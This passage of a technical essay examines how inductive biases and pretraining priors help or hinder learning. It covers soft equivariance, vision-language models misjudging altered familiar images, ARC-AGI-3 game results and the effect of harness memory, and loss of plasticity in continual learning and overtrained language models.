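The researchers then trained both kinds of agent from scratch on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning any settings. The fully adaptive agent did much better on average than the one with all the Atari rules, and rarely did worse. On average, it also beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks.

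The result meets the three tests for a wrong-environment failure, at least for the rules as a package, but it doesn't show which rule caused the failure. Clipping can't have distorted the rewards in the control tasks, because those rewards were already between 0 and 1. The observations weren't images, so Hessel and colleagues sensibly removed the convolutional layers from both agents. They had therefore already removed one unsuitable bias by hand before the comparison began.

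They were inspired by the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo learned from human games, used features designed for Go, and exploited the symmetries of the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, but this generally isn't true in chess, because pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero used neither the Go-specific knowledge nor the human games. It became stronger at Go than its predecessor and could also learn chess and shogi. Several things changed between the two programs, so their results don't show how much any one bias held AlphaGo back.

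### Soft biases as an alternative

Designers can keep much of the benefit of a symmetry without making it absolute. *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (2021) adds an ordinary layer to each equivariant layer of a network and sums their outputs. As *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) explains, training penalises the two sets of weights, $W_1$ for the equivariant layer and $W_2$ for the ordinary one, by

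$$\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\|W_2\|^2}{2\sigma_2^2},$$

with $\sigma_2$ much smaller than $\sigma_1$. If $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.1$, a weight in the ordinary layer incurs 100 times the penalty of an equal weight in the equivariant layer. The network therefore follows the symmetry unless the data give it good reason not to.

A small calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the correct answer for an object is $a+b$ when it is upright and $a-b$ when it is upside down, so $b$ measures how much orientation matters. Both orientations are equally common, and each observation has noise with a variance of 1. One learner estimates $b$ freely, one has a soft preference for $b=0$ with $\sigma_2 = 0.1$, and one fixes $b=0$ as a hard constraint. The table gives the expected squared error of their estimates of $b$.

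| True effect | Examples | No preference | Soft preference | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| $b = 0$ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 100 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

The soft preference is nearly as good as the hard constraint when the symmetry holds. If the symmetry fails, the soft learner begins almost as badly as the hard one but improves with more data, though it still does worse than the learner with no preference.

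Vision transformers can have a soft bias towards convolution. In ConViT, a 2021 design, some attention units start out focusing on nearby image patches, much as a convolutional filter does. Each unit has an adjustable gate that sets how much it relies on the patches' positions versus their content. Training can shift the gate towards content if that fits the data better.

Wilson recommends this approach in general, and his penalised polynomial has the same kind of bias. He argues that a mild preference for simple solutions explains why very large networks can fit even random labels and still generalise well on real data.

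### Where a hard constraint still does better

Soft biases have drawbacks of their own. The extra layers of a residual pathway need more memory and computation, and the designer has to choose the strength of the penalty. A soft bias also doesn't guarantee that the symmetry will hold exactly. Small violations can build up in a long physical simulation, and Lippmann and Hamprecht note that the consistency of equivariant networks is particularly important for keeping such simulations stable.

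A hard constraint is also useful when the training data cover only some of the transformations. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tested this with very small networks trained on a limited range of orientations. An equivariant network with about 3,500 weights could apply what it learned to all the orientations it had not seen. An ordinary network had no built-in way to do this, and making it larger or giving it more varied data from the same range did not make up for the missing constraint. The symmetry held exactly in the test task, so the results can't show what would happen if the unseen orientations followed different rules.

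Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a soft alternative on molecules. They trained an unconstrained network with an extra penalty for errors on rotated copies of the training data. This needed six times the computation, and the error fell no faster with scale than it did without the penalty. They tested only one such penalty, and others might do better. For isolated molecules, though, there is little reason to make the symmetry soft, because their energy does not depend on their orientation and new data will not contradict this.

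### When a soft bias becomes rigid

A soft bias can adjust only while the network is learning. Suppose engineers train a network with a residual pathway on objects whose orientation never matters. The penalty keeps the ordinary layers' weights close to zero. If they then freeze the network and use it to read digits, it confuses 6s and 9s much as a network with a hard constraint would.

Earlier experience can strengthen the preference even if learning continues. In the calculation above, the soft learner needs 100 examples before its average estimate reaches half of the true $b$. If it has first seen 1,000 examples from an environment where orientation didn't matter, and it weights old and new examples equally, it needs 1,100 new ones to get that far. The earlier examples account for 1,000 of those, and the original design for only 100.

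## Pretrained models that follow what they learned against what they observe

Developers pretrain a large language model by having it predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, often with images as well. Its weights are usually fixed when people use it, so it can adapt to a new situation only through its context: the prompt, any images and whatever the model has already written. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change the weights, but may get harder after very long pretraining. Wang and colleagues' bandit agents also had to adapt with fixed weights.

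### Pretraining as a prior

A model trained to predict should combine what it observes with how common each possibility is. Suppose a photo of a dog seems to show a fifth leg. In ordinary photos, this is nearly always a tail, a shadow or a second dog behind the first. If one dog in a million really has five legs, and the picture is a thousand times more likely if the fifth leg is real, the odds are still a thousand to one that the dog has four. A model that has learned these frequencies should answer "four".

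Suppose half of the dogs in a test have five legs. The same picture now makes five legs a thousand times more likely than four, but the frozen model still starts from the old odds. This is label shift, since only the frequencies have changed. A warning in the prompt that the dog may be unusual is also evidence and should remove much of the preference for "four".

An ideal predictor would behave that way. A real network might instead recognise a dog and recall "four" without using the legs in the picture, in which case a clearer picture might not help at all.

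### Familiar pictures with one thing changed

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models that take both images and text. They altered pictures of familiar things, checked every image by hand, and asked the models neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has. The table gives the average accuracy of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

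| Pictures | Typical change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A third leg on a bird or a fifth on a mammal | 2% |
| Game boards | One row or column too many or too few | 2% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced in the starting position | 26% |
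| Optical illusions | Shapes redrawn so that the well-known answer is wrong | 51% |

The models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17.05 per cent on the test. The illusion task inflated this average, because its questions had yes-or-no answers and half of its illusions were unaltered originals. Without that task, the average is about 11 per cent.

Overall, 75.70 per cent of the models' answers were the familiar ones. This figure includes correct answers to the unaltered illusions, so it isn't the share of errors that came from the bias. Vo and colleagues give that share for animals, where 94 per cent of wrong answers were the normal number of legs. For the grids, 56 per cent of wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. The researchers invented these grids, so the models must have picked up the misleading expectation from the image itself.

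The perfect score on the unaltered pictures doesn't show that the models can count, because a model that recognises a dog and recalls that dogs have four legs would get the same score.

Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, to find out whether the models had the information they needed. Its image encoder turns a picture into numbers, which a language model then processes. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output correctly distinguished four-legged mammals from five-legged ones 95 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained on the language model's last layer did so 89 per cent of the time. Yet the full model answered "four" for 99 per cent of the five-legged mammals. The classifiers may have relied partly on traces left by the image editor, which would make the legs seem better represented than they were. The model also correctly distinguished four plain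 rectangles from five only 66 per cent of the time, so poor counting probably contributed to its errors.

Removing the background gave the clearest evidence that the familiar context contributed to the errors. The same five models counted the same objects, but their accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent and their share of familiar answers fell from 76 to 35 per cent. Familiar answers fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose, so other mistakes replaced many of them.

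Moondream-2B, one of the small models trained to mark the position of each object they count, counted the animals' legs correctly 74 per cent of the time but got none of the patterned grids right. People who saw each animal for two seconds were almost perfect.

### Hints, examples and longer reasoning

Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised their average accuracy by just 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Vo and colleagues then tried giving two of the models stronger help with the animals.

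| Added to the prompt | o4-mini: correct | o4-mini: familiar answer | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% | 97% | 10% | 80% |
| A labelled four-legged and a labelled five-legged animal | 2% | 81% | 25% | 71% |
| The same examples, with labels described as verified | 3% | 78% | 24% | 73% |
| Verified examples and a warning that this animal has an unusual number of legs | 8% | 13% | 61% | 30% |

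With the warning, o4-mini largely stopped giving the familiar answer, so its bias toward that answer was not a hard constraint. But nearly four-fifths of its answers were other wrong numbers. In some cases, its written reasoning included doubts about the labels on the examples.

GPT-4.1's improvement looks more like evidence overriding a soft prior, but the prompt may also have made the answer easier to guess. Of the 91 animals in the test, 68 were five-legged mammals. A model that always answered "five", based on the warning and the five-legged example, would have scored about 75 per cent without using the picture.

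On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to overthinking, but the hardest pictures may also prompt the longest reasoning. Given tools to crop and enlarge images, o4-mini used them for only 30 per cent of questions. It got 52 per cent of those right, but its overall accuracy was only 25 per cent, compared with 23 per cent without the tools. It may have used the tools mainly when it had already detected something odd.

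The newer GPT-5 averaged 31 per cent on the test. It reached 85 per cent on the chess pieces but only 5 per cent on the animals.

### Paired pictures with small counts

If a picture has many things to count, a wrong answer may just be a miscount, so *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used mostly small numbers. It made 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. It tested 16 models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off.

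| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, correct | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Models, correct | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Models, familiar but wrong | – | 39.1% |
| Models, other error | 8.4% | 11.4% |

People saw each picture for only a few seconds, so the altered pictures weren't hard to read. About 77 per cent of the models' errors on them were the familiar number. Other errors were only slightly more common than on the ordinary pictures, so familiar answers account for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. (Recall may have hidden some miscounts on the ordinary pictures.)

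These results came from multiple-choice questions, but accuracy on altered pictures was similar, at 46.8 per cent, when the models wrote their own answers. The rise from 17 to about 50 per cent between the two studies doesn't show that models improved, because *CounterCount* has different pictures, smaller numbers and some much more obvious changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but got only 47.5 per cent of the altered ones right.

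The models wrongly gave the familiar number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. This makes sense if the models fill gaps from memory, since an extra tail is visible in the picture.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the bias:

- Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word such as "animal" changed almost nothing, which suggests that the picture itself triggered the expectation.
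- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some pictures were altered also raised it by 4.3 points, while people's accuracy barely changed.
- Switching on reasoning raised it by 3.8 points in the four models they tested this way.
- Increasing the weight that the networks gave to the relevant part of the picture raised it by 3.3 points. This figure is an upper estimate, because the researchers chose the best of twelve settings for each model.

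The last result suggests that the models had some information about the correct number but gave it too little weight. Still, all the gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people. It also isn't clear whether larger models are more or less biased. Vo and colleagues compared two pairs of open models and found more bias in the larger model of each pair, while Alzahrani and colleagues found less bias in the larger models of most families.

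### Predicting planets without learning gravity

A model can also learn to predict one thing very well without acquiring a bias that helps with a related task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in ten million simulated sequences. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

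They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

$$F = G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for a formula that described its force predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities gave the correct law every time.

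A model could predict the training orbits without learning Newton's law, by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions. Similarly, the CoinRun agents could succeed in training by learning either "go right" or "go to the coin". But the orbit experiment does not establish a wrong-environment failure, because it did not compare the transformer with a similar network that had no pretraining. The comparison model received better information, so it shows what the transformer failed to learn, but not whether pretraining made it worse.

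Vafa and colleagues did include such a control in an experiment with the board game Othello. They fine-tuned networks on many small tasks whose answers depended only on the current board. A network that had learned to use the board should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same board, and usually differently if they don't. The researchers scored both abilities on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

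| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Pretrained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Pretraining did not help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Four other types of network got better at treating identical boards alike, but mostly got worse at telling different ones apart. The pretrained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. This grouping is enough to predict a legal move, but two boards in the same group can differ in which player has more pieces. A bias that suited the original task could therefore hurt the network's performance on a new one.

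Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the planet model's failure to its built-in biases. The original design divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own random starting code. The codes for neighbouring positions therefore started out no more alike than those for distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. They instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

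The new network predicted orbits well, but what it represented internally depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a simple readout could recover the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with about 0.9. With two positions, it recovered the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the orbit, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

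The network with 100 positions made better long-range predictions because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer who judged the networks only by their predictions would therefore pick the one that represented force less well. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would do better in truly new situations, but they did not test this. Their task was also simpler than the original, because every planet orbited a sun with the same gravitational pull.

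### Games without instructions

A model that counts legs has all the evidence at once, but in a game with unknown rules it has to gather evidence through its own moves and keep track of what it finds. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 such games on a 64-by-64 grid. Models receive each frame as text, with no explanation of the controls or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

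The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. A model could get 0.43 per cent by completing the first level of about one game in fifteen as efficiently as a good human player and doing nothing else.

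ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not how to use it. In one game, Opus had identified by its sixth move that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

The models also often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It wasted moves testing things that would only make sense in Breakout.

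Sometimes an early success hurt later play. The first level of one game was easy enough that Opus finished it in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but went on considering others.

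This analysis can suggest explanations but can't establish how common each one is. AI coding tools first compared the reasoning with the correct strategies, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate run designed to draw out its thoughts, not from the one that produced its official score. A model that mentions Tetris in its reasoning might also have made the same moves without the comparison to Tetris.

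### Restoring the models' memory

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered a different explanation for the low scores. It attributed them partly to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. It also removed the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame takes up 4,096 characters at one character per cell, so the model could see at most about 42 frames.

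OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with a harness changed to keep the model's private reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. It reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. OpenAI was also testing its own model and recommending its own software, though ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind.

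That evidence came in September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for a newer model. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The provider's harness preserved Astra's private reasoning and condensed long histories. The test used games that were not public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
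| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. The amount of reasoning hardly affected its score with that harness, but with the standard harness the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much it reasoned. Astra may have needed much of the extra reasoning with the standard harness to work out again what it had already known.

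Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, the model may do that work in private reasoning, which is lost.

### A rigid prior or a lost memory

Astra's weights were the same on both harnesses, so the 36-point difference at maximum effort must come from how each harness handled the model's context. Many of Astra's failures on the standard harness were therefore not caused by a prior too strong for the games' evidence to overcome. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement supports the same conclusion.

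Lost memory can't fully explain the earlier scores, however. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the standard harness and Astra scored 62.7 per cent, although both lost their private reasoning between moves. Astra may have done better because it writes better notes, starts with better guesses about how games work, or gives up wrong guesses sooner. ARC Prize was struck by Astra's notes, which recorded objects, rules and plans in shorthand.

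The two explanations can also work together. Suppose a model starts out considering Breakout a thousand times more likely than the game it is actually playing, a preference of about 10 bits. If each frame gives 0.2 bits of evidence against Breakout, 50 frames bring the odds to even. But a model that can see only the last 42 frames never has more than 8.4 bits of evidence, so it still favours Breakout by about three to one however long it plays. Forgetting makes a soft bias act like a hard one. Good notes can prevent this by preserving evidence from frames the model can no longer see.

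Bad notes can do the opposite. If Opus recorded that clicking teleports its character but not the moves that led it to think so, it would later have the conclusion but no way to check it. So its false theory in the second level could come from a strong prior, lost memory or both. GPT-5.5's habit of reconsidering old possibilities is easier to explain by forgetting, since it repeatedly had to work out the game again.

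Even a frozen model can do far better when given a suitable strategy from outside. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a variant of one game, the earlier Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built by hand. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The harness added its own bias, which suited the first game but not the second.

Astra's results refute the claim that pretrained models with frozen weights can't learn the rules of unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. They don't show whether a rigid prior limited the earlier models. OpenAI reported no rerun of GPT-5.5 with its memory restored, and ARC Prize's article on Astra reports none for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

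It is also unclear how new the games were to Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of similar generated games, and the benchmark's designers believe that something like this happened with its two earlier versions. For example, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours although the prompt didn't mention it. ARC Prize's report contains no evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra. But if it did, Astra's high score would partly reflect a learned bias that fits the games, and Astra might still fail at a different kind of game. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

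The scores also don't show whether Astra would correctly count the legs of a five-legged dog. The games don't closely resemble anything familiar, so a model can do well without overruling a strong expectation about a particular object. Neither altered-image study included Astra. Lost memory can't explain the errors in those studies, because the model had the whole picture when it answered.

The method Dubey and colleagues used with human players could separate the two explanations. Researchers could give a model the same game with plain blocks, with accurate familiar graphics and with misleading ones, and run each version with and without memory. If the model's only problem is forgetting, then a model with memory should do no worse with misleading graphics than with plain blocks. If it still does worse, that would be evidence of a prior that the model is slow to abandon.

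## How early training reduces a network's ability to learn later

While a model's weights are frozen, only its context can correct a wrong expectation. Developers can also train the weights on data from the new environment, but this works only if the network can still learn well. Long or narrow early training can reduce this ability, which is called plasticity.

### Wrong beliefs and damaged learning

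A Bayesian learner with a wrong prior still updates correctly on new evidence. The forager that expected red berries to be safe counted the hundredth berry as much as the first. A neural network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. How much it learns from an example therefore depends on the weights it has after earlier training.

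We can tell the two problems apart by using the fact that Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the data arrive in. Suppose one network trains on half of a data set and then on all of it, while a fresh copy trains on all of it from the start. Two Bayesian learners trained this way would end up with identical beliefs if they counted each example once. If the first network ends up worse, a reasonable prior can't be the explanation, since both networks have seen the same evidence.

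Plasticity loss also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. Plasticity loss can occur even in an environment that never changes, so not every case results from a change in environment.

### Starting from yesterday's weights

Companies that receive new data every day would like to continue training yesterday's network instead of starting again. Engineers call this a warm start. Ash and Adams tested it in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). They split a set of labelled images at random, trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, and then trained it on both halves together. The table compares its percentage accuracy on new images with that of a network trained on both halves from random weights. All the networks are ResNets.

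| Images | Training method | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | Plain gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | Plain gradient descent | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Plain gradient descent | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| SVHN | Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 |

(Adam is a common training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.)

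The warm-started networks fitted their training images as well as the fresh ones did, so they could still learn new examples, but they generalised less well. Even a few passes through the first half of the data weakened generalisation somewhat. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, lost very little. Its error has a single lowest point, so where training starts matters much less.

Ash and Adams then searched for training settings that would close the gap. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train and their final weights correlated little with their starting weights, so they had in effect lost the benefit of the earlier training.

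The remedy that worked better was to shrink every weight towards zero and add a little random noise before each new round of training:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

Shrinking keeps most of what the network has learned. In a three-layer ReLU network without constant terms, halving every weight multiplies the final scores by $0.5^3$, or an eighth. The class with the highest score stays the same, but a two-class prediction made with 98 per cent confidence drops to 62 per cent. This lower confidence evens out the gradients, which are otherwise much larger for new images than for familiar ones, on which the network is already confident. The noise destroys some detail. More shrinking generally gave better accuracy but longer training, so the network still loses part of its head start. A version in *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) keeps 40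 per cent of each old weight and adds 10 per cent of a fresh random one.

### Agents that overfit their first experiences

A reinforcement learner collects its own data, so if it learns badly, it may also collect worse data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. "Primacy bias" is their term for an agent's tendency to overfit its early experiences in a way that harms later learning.

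In one extreme test, an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run collected 100 data points and then updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone. It then returned to normal training, but still had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

Nobody would train an agent like that in practice, but an agent that made nine updates per step instead of the standard one also performed poorly. It may never have collected good data, like the pessimistic agent that never pulled its improved lever. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues gave the failed agent's buffer to an identical agent with fresh weights, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The new agent also went on to collect its own data, so the old buffer may not have been enough by itself, but it clearly contained useful evidence that the first agent had failed to use.

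The remedy is to periodically reset the last layers of the agent's networks to random weights, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping the buffer. The table gives the average of the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of extreme scores.

| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated control | 501 | 656 |
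| DrQ, simulated control from images | 569 | 762 |

A reset destroys the agent's current behaviour but keeps the buffer of its past experience. Performance drops sharply and, in tasks where the bias was not a problem, returns to its old level within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well made the agents much worse. Resets therefore suit a learner that can store its past experience and tolerate acting badly for a while. The experiments didn't test resets after a real change of environment, when the buffer would be full of outdated experience and the fresh layers might simply learn the old habits again.

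### Thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether networks can keep learning through a very long series of task changes. Each task was to distinguish between two of 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 images per task, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to another pair of classes. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

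Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent were up to 88 per cent accurate on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network (one with no hidden layers), and some did worse. Well-tuned networks typically improved over the first tasks before they declined.

The same pattern appeared when an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes, five at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it beat networks trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than theirs.

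In a third experiment, the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and a simulated ant had to relearn how to walk each time. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. But it also failed when the friction stayed constant. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. An agent's changing behaviour alters the data it learns from, even when its environment stays the same.

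### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany the loss of plasticity.

Some units become inactive. If a ReLU unit's weighted input sum is negative for every example, its output is always zero, and a tiny change in its weights leaves it at zero. The gradient is then zero, so training can't change the unit's weights. In a series of 800 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a new way, up to a quarter of the units became inactive.

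The weights also grow. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) cites one reason this may slow learning under Adam, which is that Adam limits how far a weight can move in one step. If the limit is 0.001, changing a weight from 0.1 to −0.1 takes at least 200 steps, while changing one from 10 to −10 takes at least 20,000.

Finally, the features lose diversity. If $p_k$ is the share of a layer's activity that lies in direction $k$, its effective rank is

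$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

A layer whose activity is spread equally across four directions has an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97 per cent of the activity and the other three have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Such a layer may be adequate for the current task, but it leaves the network few different features to build on when it learns the next one.

Dohare and colleagues designed continual backpropagation to counter all three changes. It trains the network as usual but gives each unit a usefulness score, a running average of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often it picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The renewed unit then has no effect on the network's output until training changes its outgoing weights. Because a new unit's score starts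 at zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while.

In the experiment with 100 classes, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, which completely prevented the loss of plasticity. Shrinking and perturbing the weights only reduced the loss, perhaps because it disturbs every weight, including the useful ones. Continual backpropagation erases only what the least-used units have learned. This usually does little harm, but a unit that does nothing in the current environment may have been useful in an earlier one and could be useful again.

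A penalty on large weights also helped in many cases, but in the ant experiment it kept the weights too small for the agent to commit to a good way of walking.

None of the three changes fully explains the loss. Networks trained with Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lost more plasticity than ordinary networks, even though both had similar numbers of dead units, weight sizes and diversity. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several such measures and found that each rose with plasticity on some problems and fell as plasticity rose on others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found no earlier explanation that worked in every setting. According to *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), several independent mechanisms cause the loss, so a remedy for one may not affect another.

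### Language models with very long pretraining

All these networks were small. For language models, the best-known evidence comes from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters (weights), saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Pretraining on 3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, gave a better base model than pretraining on 2.3 trillion. But after fine-tuning, the longer-trained model did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions and about 2 per cent worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, which put it level with a model pretrained on half as much text.

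Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. A simplified linear network with two layers of width $d$ shows how this can happen. Learning one more feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the pretraining error by $\sigma^2$. But noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in the weights now damages that feature too, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The total change in error is

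$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma.$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the error after the noise by 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Pretraining learns the strong features first, so beyond some point each further feature lowers the error before the noise but raises it afterwards.

Fine-tuning with smaller steps disturbs the weights less, but it can also prevent the model from learning the new task well. Whether longer pretraining does harm overall depends on how small those steps can be.

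An overtrained model has almost the opposite problem from a dead unit. A dead unit's weights no longer move, but an overtrained model changes too readily and loses old abilities in the process. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes such models as more plastic.

They also dispute that the amount of text alone is the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, towards the end of pretraining. In a valley of the error surface with curvature, or sharpness, $s$, each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta s$, so training is stable only if $s$ is below $2/\eta$. Cutting the rate to a tenth lets the model settle in a valley up to ten times as sharp, where later changes to the weights increase the error more. In SmolLM3-3B, sharpness stayed flat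 while the learning rate was constant and surged when the developers lowered it. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It also doesn't fully rule out long pretraining as a cause. Springer and colleagues had trained small models from scratch, each with a learning rate that fell to zero, and sensitivity still rose with the amount of text. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so that comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of longer pretraining from the effect of low learning rates.

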